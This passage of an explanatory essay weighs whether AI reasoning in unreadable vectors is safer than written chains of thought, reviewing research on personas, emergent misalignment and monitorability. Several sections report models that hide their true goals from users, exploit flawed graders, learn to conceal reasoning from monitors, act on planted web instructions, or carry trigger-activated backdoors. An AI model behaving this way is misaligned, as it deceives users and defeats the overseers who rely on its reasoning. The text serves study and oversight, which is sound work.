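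Chinese is an exception. Although there is a great deal of Chinese text on the web, the Chinese axis scored only 0.621 against English and was even less similar to those of the other languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen, a Chinese model, learned to avoid politically sensitive topics in Chinese, which would make its Chinese Assistant more of a rule-follower. If they are right, the difference comes from what the model learned in Chinese and has little to do with the language's vocabulary and grammar.

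The values that models express also vary with language, much more in some models than in others. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models the official booklets for 48 Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh and asked them to vote. GPT-5.4 was consistent across the four languages on 98% of the votes, and a Mistral model on 50%. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, posed dilemmas about twelve Chinese social values. Mistral-7B scored 63.6 for supporting these values in Chinese and 91.4 in Russian, whereas Qwen3-8B stayed between 89 and 94 in the four languages for which they report scores. The vectors that Xu and colleagues derived for these values from Chinese text also worked in the other five languages they tested, so even models whose answers vary by language seem to represent the values partly in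 the same way across languages.

Broader surveys find mostly small differences between languages. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 21 models expressed mainly secular and individualistic values in every language tested, though some expressed more traditional values in Hindi. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English with Chinese and found no significant differences for most models and cultural dimensions, but GPT and DeepSeek each differed significantly on two dimensions. Language can matter more when the subject is everyday culture. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) gives the example of a model that assumes a Spanish setting when prompted in Spanish, regardless of what the user has said about their background.

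These results support a modest version of premise 3, that the language of a conversation is one of several cues to which character a model plays. Nief and colleagues show that an opening instruction can be a strong cue. They trained a student model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, with an opening instruction that told the student it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. With no instruction, it did so in 13.0%, not much above the 8.9% measured before training.

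A reasoning medium might act as a switch in the same way. A model could be malicious after thinking in English and well behaved after thinking in vectors, or the reverse. But a character that doesn't appear in one context is still in the model. Evans described a model his team had trained on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous seafood recipes. It recommended freelancing when someone asked how to make money quickly, but recommended stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

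### Whether the chain of thought belongs to the Assistant

Premise 3 also assumes that a character does its thinking in the reasoning. Marks and colleagues raise this question in discussing neuralese but leave it open. If a model treats its chain of thought as part of the Assistant's behaviour, recording what the Assistant is thinking, their theory predicts that the chain will stay readable, because the characters the model learned from human text think in human language. If the model treats the chain as a calculation that helps it work out what the Assistant would do, the theory gives no reason to expect the chain to stay readable.

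The evidence is mixed. Evans described an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat. When asked about its goals, the model wrote in its chain of thought that it really wanted as much reward as possible but that people would not like this. It then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. The chain of thought reads like a character's private thoughts. In OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, a model wrote that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona", which sounds more like an actor preparing for a role.

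A model's answer can also contradict its chain of thought. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it does but began its answer with "No". Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions. They compare the model to an actor with contradictory stage directions, so on their reading it was still trying to play the Assistant.

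Neither possibility helps the argument for neuralese much. If the chain of thought is a calculation behind the scenes, the characters don't come from its language, so replacing that language wouldn't change them. If the chain is the Assistant's own thinking, each written thought is further evidence about which character is speaking, like the yeses and noes in Radmard's experiment, and removing the words might weaken the character. But that would weaken a good Assistant as much as a bad one, and the user's messages and the Assistant's earlier replies would still supply the same kind of evidence.

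### What heavy reinforcement learning does to personas

Some people expect heavy reinforcement learning to make personas fade, whatever language the model reasons in. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* describes a hypothetical model that has learned to predict rude Larry, polite Bob, and clever, honest Alice. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more like Bob and Alice, and light reinforcement learning may do much the same. Heavy reinforcement learning strengthens any strategy that earns reward, including ones that none of the three would use, and the post argues that the idea of personas then "completely breaks". Its main evidence is that a chain of thought can become harder to read and less faithful under enough of this training.

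That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a doctor's private shorthand may be illegible to everyone else without making the doctor a different person. Readability and character could decline together, but showing this would require measuring character separately. Critics of the persona theory also point out that the exact wording of a prompt used to affect answer quality a lot, and that this has mostly stopped as reinforcement learning has grown. The usual reply is that modern assistants respond to prompts more as a competent person would, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened one persona while weakening everything else the pretrained model could do.

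Some experimental evidence supports Marks and colleagues' impression that the theory held up during 2025. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning on reasoning models as well as with supervised training. If reinforcement learning only built narrow strategies for earning reward, training a model to give one kind of bad answer should not have affected its behavior on unrelated subjects. Evans guesses that most sophisticated goal-seeking in current models works through personas. He thinks reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, may be an exception, because the drive to earn reward may not be fully part of the Assistant's character.

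A model could also have goals that belong to none of its personas, even if those personas sound very human. Marks and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to keep people talking. The model might learn to switch between characters until it finds one that holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then behave as though it wanted to keep the user talking, even though none of the characters did.

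They think this could become more common if models learn jobs that no human character could do, such as interpreting genomic data directly or running hundreds of factories at once. But each new model's pretraining text contains more writing by and about earlier chatbots, which works against this by turning the AI assistant into a stock character in its own right that later models can build on.

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* asks where the change from selecting personas to something more alien would occur and how anyone could detect it. One could save copies of a model at several points during reinforcement learning, train each on the same small amount of insecure code, and measure how far the bad behaviour spreads. If personas are fading, it should spread less in the later copies. Comparing different models won't settle the matter, because Evans says that the relation between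 emergent misalignment and a model's strength is poorly understood, though bigger models do not seem to avoid it.

If the sceptics are right that enough reinforcement learning wears personas away, it would also do so in a model that writes English, so the change of medium would not be responsible. The resulting model would resemble the self-taught chess programs, with aims that came from the reward. Developers would have to find out what those aims were, and they would have a better chance if the model still wrote its reasoning in words.

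## Other safety arguments for unreadable reasoning

One argument is that vectors would let developers train a model's reasoning directly on good answers, without a grader that the model might learn to fool. Some people also argue for a private notation on the grounds that a model has no reason to write explanations it doesn't believe if nobody judges its reasoning.

### Tasks that software can't check

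The first argument comes from a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. It concerns tasks whose results software can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests or a valid formal proof. The author considers these tasks fairly hard to cheat on, although models have learned to cheat on coding tests. Training on them makes a model more capable, but the author doubts that it makes a model friendlier, because most of what people want from a well-behaved model has no exact test.

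The post uses inventing a joke as its example of a task without an exact grade. Reinforcement learning produces far too many attempts for people to mark, so developers usually train a second model on a sample of human marks and let it score the rest. The first model then earns reward for whatever this grader scores highly. If the grader gives high marks to any joke that comes with the sentence "Experts rate this ten out of ten", the model will learn to add that sentence. Many such faults are subtler, and developers may not notice them.

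Supervised fine-tuning needs no grader. The people who write the good answers never look at the model's attempts, so the model can't learn to trick them. The author sees this as the main benefit for alignment. Developers would also no longer have to favour tasks that are easy to grade.

The reasoning is hard to train because a collection of jokes rarely records the thinking that led to them, so the model has few examples to imitate. The model could write its own chain of thought before each joke, but ordinary fine-tuning provides no way to determine how that chain should have been different.

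### How an error travels back through three steps

Training algorithms adjust a model using a gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the error through the calculation. It is called backpropagation through time when the model applies the same parameters at several successive steps.

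A toy model has a single number as its hidden state and one parameter, w. Each reasoning step multiplies the state by w. If the question is encoded as 1 and w is 2, the state becomes 2, then 4, then 8. The right answer is 10, so the squared error is (8 − 10)² = 4.

The slope of the error at the final state is 2 × (8 − 10) = −4, so a slightly higher final state would reduce the error. Any change in the state before the last step doubles on its way to the end, which makes the slope there −8. One step earlier it is −16. To find how w should change, the algorithm multiplies the slope after each step by the state that entered the step:

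| Step | State going in | State coming out | Slope of the error at the state coming out | Contribution to the slope for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | −4 | −16 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −8 | −16 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −16 | −16 |

The contributions add up to −48, so raising w will reduce the error. If the algorithm raises w by a thousandth of 48, from 2 to 2.048, the final state goes from 8 to about 8.59 and the error falls by half. The algorithm used a single error at the end to work out how every step should change, including the first.

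Now suppose the model has to write a token after each step, and picks "2" over "3" after the first one. Raising w slightly might make "3" a little more probable, but the token is still "2", and the later steps read only the token, so gradients can't pass back through it as they can through a vector. The post therefore proposes letting a model reason for many steps in vectors, scoring it only on how probable it makes a good answer, and passing gradients back through the whole chain. Coconut-style models already train this way over short chains.

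### The same objective in text

Commenters under the post pointed out that written chains can also be trained on good answers. The model writes several chains for the same question, and each chain's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model then gives to an answer supplied by a person. If that answer has a probability of 60% after chain A and 10% after chain B, the rewards are ln(0.6) ≈ −0.51 and ln(0.1) ≈ −2.30, with an average of −1.41. Chain A is 0.90 above the average and chain B is 0.90 below it, so reinforcement learning makes chains like A more likely and chains like B less likely. This method uses no learned grader, and the people who wrote the answers still never see the model's attempts.

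This greatly weakens the argument, because escaping the grader was supposed to be the advantage of vectors. One commenter concluded that when both methods pursue the same objective, the vector method can be safer only if following gradients leads to better-behaved models than trial and error does. The post gives no reason to think it does.

The author replied that the text methods would not necessarily produce worse-aligned models, and shifted the argument to efficiency. Each written chain gets a single score for the whole chain, which doesn't identify the step that went wrong. In neuralese, a gradient shows which way to adjust every number in every vector. If the text method needs far more data, developers will in practice choose between learned graders and neuralese. The commenter thought that backpropagation through time saves computation but doesn't necessarily learn more from each example,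 though they conceded that trial and error is bad at tasks such as memorising a long string, which a model would almost never produce by chance.

Hao and colleagues came close to testing the post's recipe when they trained Coconut without written steps. It did no better than answering directly, so having a path for the gradient was not enough to teach this model to reason. The model was small and old, so the result is weak evidence about what a modern one could do.

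The post also sketches a way to give written chains more detailed feedback. A helper model would read the question and the good answer, then estimate which reasoning would have led to that answer. Its estimates would give each token a score, so the main model would learn which parts of a chain had helped. The post calls this complicated and warns that the main model might learn to exploit the helper, but considers it worth trying for anyone who cares a lot about readable reasoning. Training a model to imitate reasoning written by someone who already knew the answer carries a related danger, since it rewards justifying a conclusion after the fact.

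### Long chains, open-ended tasks and agents

In the toy model, the gradient doubled with every step back. Such changes compound over a long chain. If each step shrinks the gradient by a tenth, about 0.003% of it is left after 100 steps, and the early steps learn almost nothing. If each step enlarges it by a tenth, it grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable. The author suggests rescaling the gradient at each step, or borrowing from LSTMs, an older kind of network designed to carry information over many steps. If these remedies fail, the author is content for the post to be read as a claim that neuralese would be good if it worked. Rescaling fixes the gradient's size, but in a model with thousands of numbers per vector, its direction may also have become less informative after so many steps.

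Another technical objection is that deciding whether to think for one more step is a discrete choice, like picking a token, so gradients can't pass through it directly. This is easier to answer. A model can use a fixed number of vectors, as Coconut did with little loss in performance, or developers can use reinforcement learning for the length of the reasoning and gradients for everything else.

Tasks with many good answers are a bigger problem. One comment gives the example of thinking of a short story. Suppose the model's reasoning develops a story about a lighthouse keeper, but the training example is about a divorce. Training discourages that reasoning, however good it may be, because it made the divorce story less probable. The model's safest strategy is to think vaguely about every possible story at once, which is a poor way to write one. Jokes, the post's own example, have the same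 problem. Different wordings of one answer do no harm, so the recipe suits tasks where good answers agree in substance, such as a diagnosis on which specialists concur, though software can often check those tasks fairly well by comparing answers. Rewarding written chains for the likelihood of a good answer has the same problem, so it gives developers no reason to prefer either medium.

When an agent books a flight on a website, no gradient can travel back through the website to the agent's reasoning. The author accepts that agents therefore still need reinforcement learning, with learned graders for tasks that have no exact test. The author argues that vectors would still help a little, because training would no longer treat each silent stretch of reasoning as a long series of separate choices to reward or punish. The grader also wouldn't see the reasoning, so the model would have fewer ways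 to manipulate the grader. But developers can get this second benefit with text by hiding the reasoning from the grader, which the author agrees they should do.

A model trained only to predict good answers might be safer than an agent. One commenter observed that companies would probably build agents anyway, since agents are more useful to their customers.

### Gradients may also make the reasoning unreadable

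The post's author grants that vectors are much harder to interpret than approximate English, but thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, see the gradients themselves as a danger. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) describes backpropagation through a model's intermediate steps as especially likely to make those steps hard to monitor, much more so than reinforcement learning.

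Reinforcement learning can only favour chains that the model was already somewhat likely to write, so the search stays mostly within what the model learned from human text. Backpropagation instead calculates how to change each number in a vector to make it more useful to the next step. A vector that began close to "1,200" may end up as a blend of 1,200 and several other things that are useful to later layers, and no word need correspond to that blend. Sheffield and colleagues give the same warning about any other algorithm that makes small, continuous changes to the steps to suit whatever comes after them.

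When an ordinary language model trains on text, gradients from later words already pass through the hidden states at earlier positions, but the model still writes readable text because it also has to predict what people wrote. The risk of unreadable reasoning is greatest when nothing else in training ties the reasoning to language. The hybrid agents are consistent with this, since their training pulled their vectors towards words and nearly all the useful content of those vectors could be put into words. A developer could add similar training to the post's recipe, but it would then be less likely to find anything better than words.

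Readable reasoning also helps catch the failure that the post wants to prevent, in which a model fools its grader. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the chain of thought of another, stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. GPT-4o could tell when o3-mini was exploiting flaws in the scoring, and reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. A developer who switched to vectors to keep models from fooling graders would lose this way of catching a model that still did. That loss would matter because agents would still need graders.

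### The private-notation argument

*Gradient updates for alignment may not map onto model's reasoning*, another LessWrong post, attributes the second argument to Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. As the post describes it, requiring a model to produce readable reasoning gives it an incentive to make up polished explanations that don't match what it computed, and letting it reason in a private code would remove that incentive. The post doesn't quote Pachocki, and its only source for his view is a November 2025 YouTube video by someone else.

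Pachocki's own statements support only part of this. In a 2026 podcast interview, published as an edited transcript in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he explains that OpenAI trains ChatGPT's answers to be polite and kind, so they may leave out things about the model's motives. The chain of thought gets no such training and only has to lead to a good final answer. When he says that "allowing the models some sort of private space is important", he is talking about chains of thought in English. He says that being in English is their big advantage over hidden states, especially as the ideas become more advanced.

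By "private" Pachocki means that nobody trains the chain of thought to look good and that users don't see it. He expects that if OpenAI showed it to users, the company would eventually have to train it to be helpful and harmless, like everything else it ships. He says this was his main reason for hiding the chain of thought of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and that the worry about competitors copying it was secondary. Users see summaries instead, which he regards as a stopgap until models can talk to people while working. OpenAI's own monitors can still read the full text.

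In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that if developers reward only the outcome of the reasoning, the chain of thought "has no direct incentive in training to hide any misaligned ideas ...". He adds that a model does not need to write down bad tendencies that it can act on without a chain of thought.

He has also defended readable reasoning in public, saying in his reply to the reports about Astra that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. Hashim notes that he did not deny that Astra loops some of its layers, and reads the reply as a claim that OpenAI was doing so cautiously. Even on that reading, he was not recommending a notation that nobody can read.

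### Leaving the text alone

The incentive that Pachocki describes depends on grading the reasoning. Suppose a coding agent writes, "The function is too hard, so I'll return the values that the tests expect", and a grader lowers its reward for saying so. The agent can avoid the penalty by giving up the trick or by no longer mentioning it, and if the trick still earns reward, the agent gets more reward by not mentioning it. Baker and colleagues found that adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward can teach models to hide what they are doing. They recommend rewarding only outcomes in some of the training, so that models can express their reasoning freely.

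Further evidence comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which compares the chain of thought to private thinking that nobody punishes as a "thought crime". After a model had finished a task, the researchers asked it questions such as whether it had done anything sketchy. In preliminary results, monitors that read the chain of thought behind the model's reply got more information than monitors that read only the reply. Both texts were in ordinary language, so an unreadable notation can't explain the difference. The result fits Pachocki's account, in which developers train the answers to please people and leave the chain of thought alone.

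An unreadable notation would have one advantage. If nobody can read the reasoning, no manager can decide to make it sound nicer, so its privacy wouldn't depend on a company's self-restraint. The protection is incomplete, because a developer could still train a probe to find signs of deception in the vectors and reward the model for not setting it off, which might teach the model to deceive in ways the probe misses. In the interview, Pachocki says that hidden states are revealing partly because models have never learned to expect anyone to inspect them. Developers would need the same restraint with vectors as with text, and people would learn less from the vectors.

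Restraint is also becoming harder to practise. Pachocki observes that modern agents mix their reasoning with messages to people, calls to tools and exchanges with other AIs, and that developers have to supervise many of these. OpenAI also lists pressures that affect reasoning even when nobody grades it. Length limits encourage a model to write less down. A model may also avoid lines of thought that tend to end in a badly graded answer. For example, if privately calling a customer foolish makes a model more likely to be rude in its reply, training on the replies will discourage the private remark too. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, such pressures didn't noticeably reduce monitorability. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from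 other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. A private notation wouldn't solve any of this, because rewards for short reasoning and good answers would shape vectors as well.

Making a model's reasoning unreadable to graders has a drawback if it also makes the reasoning unreadable to everyone else. *Gradient updates for alignment may not map onto model's reasoning* warns that models with a shared private code might coordinate with each other more easily than with people. It also argues that human feedback would no longer correspond to the structures the model uses to think. The second claim is too strong, since developers could still train the model on its answers, but they could no longer point to the step where its reasoning went wrong. *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus*, from 2024, suggests training a model only in a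 dead language so that it would find it harder to manipulate people. A commenter objected that imperfect translation would make the model's reasoning harder to check.

Some researchers think developers can do better than leaving the text alone. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which for a given question is the average of

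log₂ (probability of the output given the question and the chain ÷ probability of the output given the question alone)

If a chain of thought raises the probability of the model's output from 20% to 80%, it carries log₂(4) = 2 bits about that output. The reward uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular overseer. The researchers tested this reward on three models whose chains of thought had become less revealing: one after training to shorten its reasoning, one after training against a monitor, and one after fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The training also made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged chains of thought.

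A chain of thought can be informative about a model's answer without revealing the motive behind it. For example, "I'll recommend fund B" predicts the recommendation perfectly but omits that the model chose fund B to flatter the customer. Even so, the experiments suggest that developers can put some kinds of pressure on written reasoning without teaching models to hide things, as long as the reward doesn't depend on how innocent the reasoning looks.

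## What overseers lose and whether hidden states can be read

Bakker and Anwar train models to write more informative chains of thought, but the extra information helps an overseer only if someone can read the language. How much overseers would lose if models reasoned in vectors instead depends on what people catch by reading, and on whether they could catch the same things in hidden states with probes and translators.

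### What people catch by reading

Suppose an assistant that pays a user's bills sends $400 to an account number it found on a web page. To an observer, this looks like an ordinary bill payment. Korbak and colleagues report that when instructions planted in a page mislead a model, its chain of thought often shows this, in sentences such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that reads this sentence can stop the payment. If it saw only the payment, it would have to guess the reason.

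Korbak's group, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes two other uses for chains of thought. When a model pretends to share its developers' goals, its chain of thought often reveals the pretence before the model does any harm. Chains of thought also help developers notice faulty tests, for instance when a model has memorised the answers or realised that it is being tested.

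Monitoring can work even if the chain of thought is incomplete. Sabotaging a project or copying its own weights unnoticed probably takes enough planning that a model would have to write some of it down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists a move to latent reasoning among the changes that could end this advantage. Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how many of monitoring's past successes came from models that needed to write out their reasoning rather than just tending to do so. Some harmful actions also take little thought, and a model that knows about the monitor may disguise its reasoning.

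Overseers of a model that reasons in vectors have no written reasoning to read, even if nothing in its training encourages it to hide anything. They can still examine its actions, answers and hidden states, but they can examine all of these in a model that reasons in English too. Switching to vectors therefore removes one source of evidence without adding a new kind. The loss would be small only if hidden states could supply everything that people now get from the text.

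### Detecting a planted hint

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested this on four versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. One version answered directly, one wrote out its steps, and two reasoned in six vectors, using CODI and SIM-CoT. All four answered school word problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

Some questions came with a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is 1020". The monitors had to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers knew when this had happened because they ran every question with and without the hint, but the monitors got only the run with the hint. The hints were always correct. A small model rarely arrives at a particular wrong answer by itself, so if the hints had been wrong, a monitor could have checked whether the answer matched the hint.

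At first the models did not use hints reliably. CODI's accuracy on the word problems fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the user supplied the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four versions to exploit hints and saved copies that relied on hints to different degrees.

Some monitors were language models that read the text a version produced, or words the researchers extracted from its vectors. Another was a probe on the hidden states at the answer. The researchers scored each monitor by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random case of hint-following as more suspicious than a random case without it. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

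The probe was the best monitor for most tasks and versions. Reading the text worked well on word problems when the model wrote its steps, because the steps often contradicted the answer. In one case, the equations led to 80 but the model answered 60. When a hint had changed the answer, the last step contradicted the model's answer 79% of the time, compared with 4% in other cases.

Hints left fewer traces on the everyday questions, since a model can find a plausible reason for almost any option. Only 26% of the answers changed by hints were missing from the reasoning, compared with 7% of other answers. To confirm that such mismatches mattered, the researchers paired the changed answers with reasoning from unrelated questions, and the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

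Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasons in words or vectors. Their tests on unfamiliar questions complicate this conclusion. The table gives the scores on second sets of word problems (SVAMP) and everyday questions (SIQA), with the change from the original sets in brackets. The text monitors read whatever each version normally writes, which in three of the four cases is just an answer.

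| How the model reasons | Word problems, text monitor | Word problems, probe | Everyday questions, text monitor | Everyday questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 0.87 (0.00) | 0.90 (−0.01) | 0.67 (−0.04) | 0.88 (−0.06) |
| Written steps | 0.89 (−0.03) | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.64 (−0.04) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| CODI | 0.81 (0.00) | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.64 (−0.14) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| SIM-CoT | 0.78 (−0.03) | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.62 (−0.17) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

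The probe did nearly as well on word problems whichever way the model reasoned. On everyday questions, its accuracy fell far more with the two vector models, and with SIM-CoT it was close to guessing. This is a serious weakness because a real overseer would often face unfamiliar questions.

Monitors also scored high on the version without steps, which had no intermediate reasoning to inspect. On SVAMP, a monitor that read only the question, the hint and this version's answer scored 0.87. Because the hints were always right, a hint could change an answer only if the model would otherwise have got the question wrong. So the monitors may have learned to recognise questions that were too hard for the model rather than to read its reasoning.

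The probe also needed over a thousand training examples per task, labelled by running each question twice. Nobody can label a model's secret plans that way. Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model given written instructions and no special training, scored 0.87 on SVAMP by reading the equations. A reader of text can also notice misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for, which a probe trained to detect hints can't do.

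Such small models and short chains are weak evidence about the tasks that most worry Korbak and colleagues. The original word problems took about three steps on average, and the written reasoning consisted of bare equations. On the everyday questions, the version without steps got 68.3% right and the one with written steps got 62.9%, so the model did not need to write them. Nothing in the experiment resembles a plan that develops over thousands of vectors. Ferreira and colleagues also tested only one kind of misbehaviour, which they had trained into the models, and did not test whether reinforcement learning would teach a model to evade the probe.

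### Bad reasoning behind good answers

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, studied the case in which a model reasons about doing harm and then answers normally. This is harder to detect than the use of a hint that changes the answer, because the answer doesn't reveal the reasoning. He trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with Coconut's method on 10,000 stories about social situations, each paired with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning, both written by GPT-4o.

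Ramjee added two meaningless tokens to the vocabulary as triggers. The first made the model reason immorally, and the second allowed it to act on that reasoning. GPT-4o then judged the answers to 1,000 new stories:

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning the model had learned to use | Moral answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| First only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Second only | Moral | 93.8% |
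| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

With the first trigger alone, over 91% of the answers were moral, so someone who read only those would have noticed almost nothing. Adding the second trigger showed that the model had been ready to do harm. Ramjee could therefore identify the dangerous state without interpreting any vectors.

He then trained probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second, and tested them on prompts with only the first trigger and prompts with none. A probe on the first of the six vectors was right 89.4% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later vector, to 58.3% at the last. Ramjee suggests that the model makes a harmful plan early and then suppresses it, and recommends focusing monitoring on the early vectors.

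The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that a probe could have succeeded by detecting leftover traces of the first trigger. In both comparisons, that token was present on one side and absent on the other, and its traces would also fade from vector to vector. Ramjee could test for this explanation by adding a third token that doesn't affect the model's morals and seeing whether the probe reacts to it. The results also come from one very small model with misbehaviour that he deliberately built in.

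In the hint experiment, Ferreira and colleagues got their best results at the answer because the behaviour they were looking for changed the answer. Ramjee's model, by contrast, gave much the same answers with and without the harmful reasoning, and the difference had almost disappeared by the last vector. An overseer who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would have to monitor the whole chain.

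### A larger model with vectors close to words

DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model with 26 billion parameters, provides evidence at a larger scale. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 rounds, rather than writing from left to right. After each round it passes on a draft of the text and a vector for every position. The vector is an average of the embeddings of the tokens that might go there, weighted by their probabilities, so it can represent both "eight" and "nine" as candidates at once.

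In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested how much of each vector the model needed. They rebuilt the vectors from only the eight most probable tokens at each position, or from only those with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science tests. Most of the tokens above 3% were guesses at the final text. Even in the first rounds, over 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a token that ended up at or near the same position.

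On standard tests of monitorability, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4, the ordinary model it derives from. It had one advantage in these tests because it writes a long response as many blocks, one after another, the way an ordinary model writes tokens.

But the final text can leave out a step that the model needed. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor would have to keep the earlier drafts to find that 3. In another case the model had to give its answer before its reasons. It first wrote 9, worked out the reasons, and then changed the 9 to an 8, but the finished text doesn't show that it settled on the answer last.

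The researchers warn against assuming that future models will be this easy to read. DiffusionGemma's design pulls its vectors towards the embeddings of words, and a different design or a lot of reinforcement learning for correct answers might make the vectors much harder to read. Zou and colleagues trained hybrid agents whose vectors were close to words for a similar reason. Such readable vectors are of little use to anyone who wants to escape human language, since a vector that a few English words can replace still depends on what those words mean.

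### Matching messages by what they make a listener believe

Vectors that are less like words have to be translated before people can read them. Bakker and Anwar distinguish three ways monitoring can fail: the chain of thought lacks the relevant information, it contains the information in a form nobody can easily understand, or the monitor misjudges a clear text. Translation addresses the second problem, but a clear but wrong translation can mislead the monitor.

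For their simulated cars, Andreas and colleagues measured how far apart a vector and an English phrase would leave a listener's beliefs about the sender's situation. Suppose a vector makes it 80% likely that the other car is in the crossing and 20% likely that it is waiting. "I'm going through" would make these 75% and 25%, and "you go first" 10% and 90%. The mismatch is the sum, over the possible situations, of

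p(situation given the vector) × ln(p(situation given the vector) ÷ p(situation given the phrase))

The mismatch is about 0.007 for "I'm going through" (0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.75) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.25)) and about 1.36 for "you go first", so the method picks the first phrase. The full method averages the mismatch over everything the listener might already know. Andreas and colleagues proved that, in a simple game with rewards from 0 to 1, a rational listener who relies on translations with an average mismatch of D loses at most √(2D) in reward.

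"Translating Neuralese" tested each translation by giving it to a listener program along with two possible situations and asking which one the sender had been in. On the driving game, where the program agreed with real people 77% of the time, it picked correctly from translated vectors 57% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The program scored 77% with messages from people, and cars that shared a language scored 85%. The method worked better in simpler games about colours and birds.

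Success at a task doesn't guarantee that a translation is accurate, because a listener can act correctly on a false belief. Suppose that a listener whose language has only "few" and "many" for the sides of a shape must pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. If the hexagon is large and the listener associates large shapes with few sides, translating "hexagon" as "few" gets the right lever pulled but leaves the listener wrongly believing that the shape has few sides. Andreas and colleagues therefore translate by matching beliefs instead of actions. But their method can only choose from phrases that people used in the game, so it will translate a strategy that no person used into the nearest human one.

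It also requires a list of the situations a message could be about. At a crossing, these are the positions of the cars, but nobody could write such a list for a vector in the middle of a legal argument.

### Reading a vector as a list of words

A language model uses a table to convert its top hidden state into scores for possible next tokens. In 2020 nostalgebraist applied this table to hidden states from lower layers, a method called the logit lens. The method gives a ranked list of tokens for any vector and needs no training.

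When Ferreira and colleagues applied it to the word problems, it often produced numbers from the calculation. A monitor trained on these lists did about as well as one trained on written equations. On the everyday questions, the most common words the method found in CODI's vectors were "typically", "especially" and "generally", which are no help in understanding the reasoning.

The logit lens assumes that a direction in a lower layer means the same as it does at the top. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from July 2026, corrects for this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how researchers measured the effect of a slight change in a hidden state on the top layer, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get one table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read a hidden state h, they compute

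word scores = U × normalise(J × h)

where U is the model's own scoring table and "normalise" rescales the vector. Leaving out J gives the logit lens. The averaging is meant to pick out words that the hidden state disposes the model to say in general, even if it never says them in this particular text.

The researchers tested these readings by changing the model's hidden states. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These results are much stronger evidence than a plausible list of words, because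 they show that the model was using the concept.

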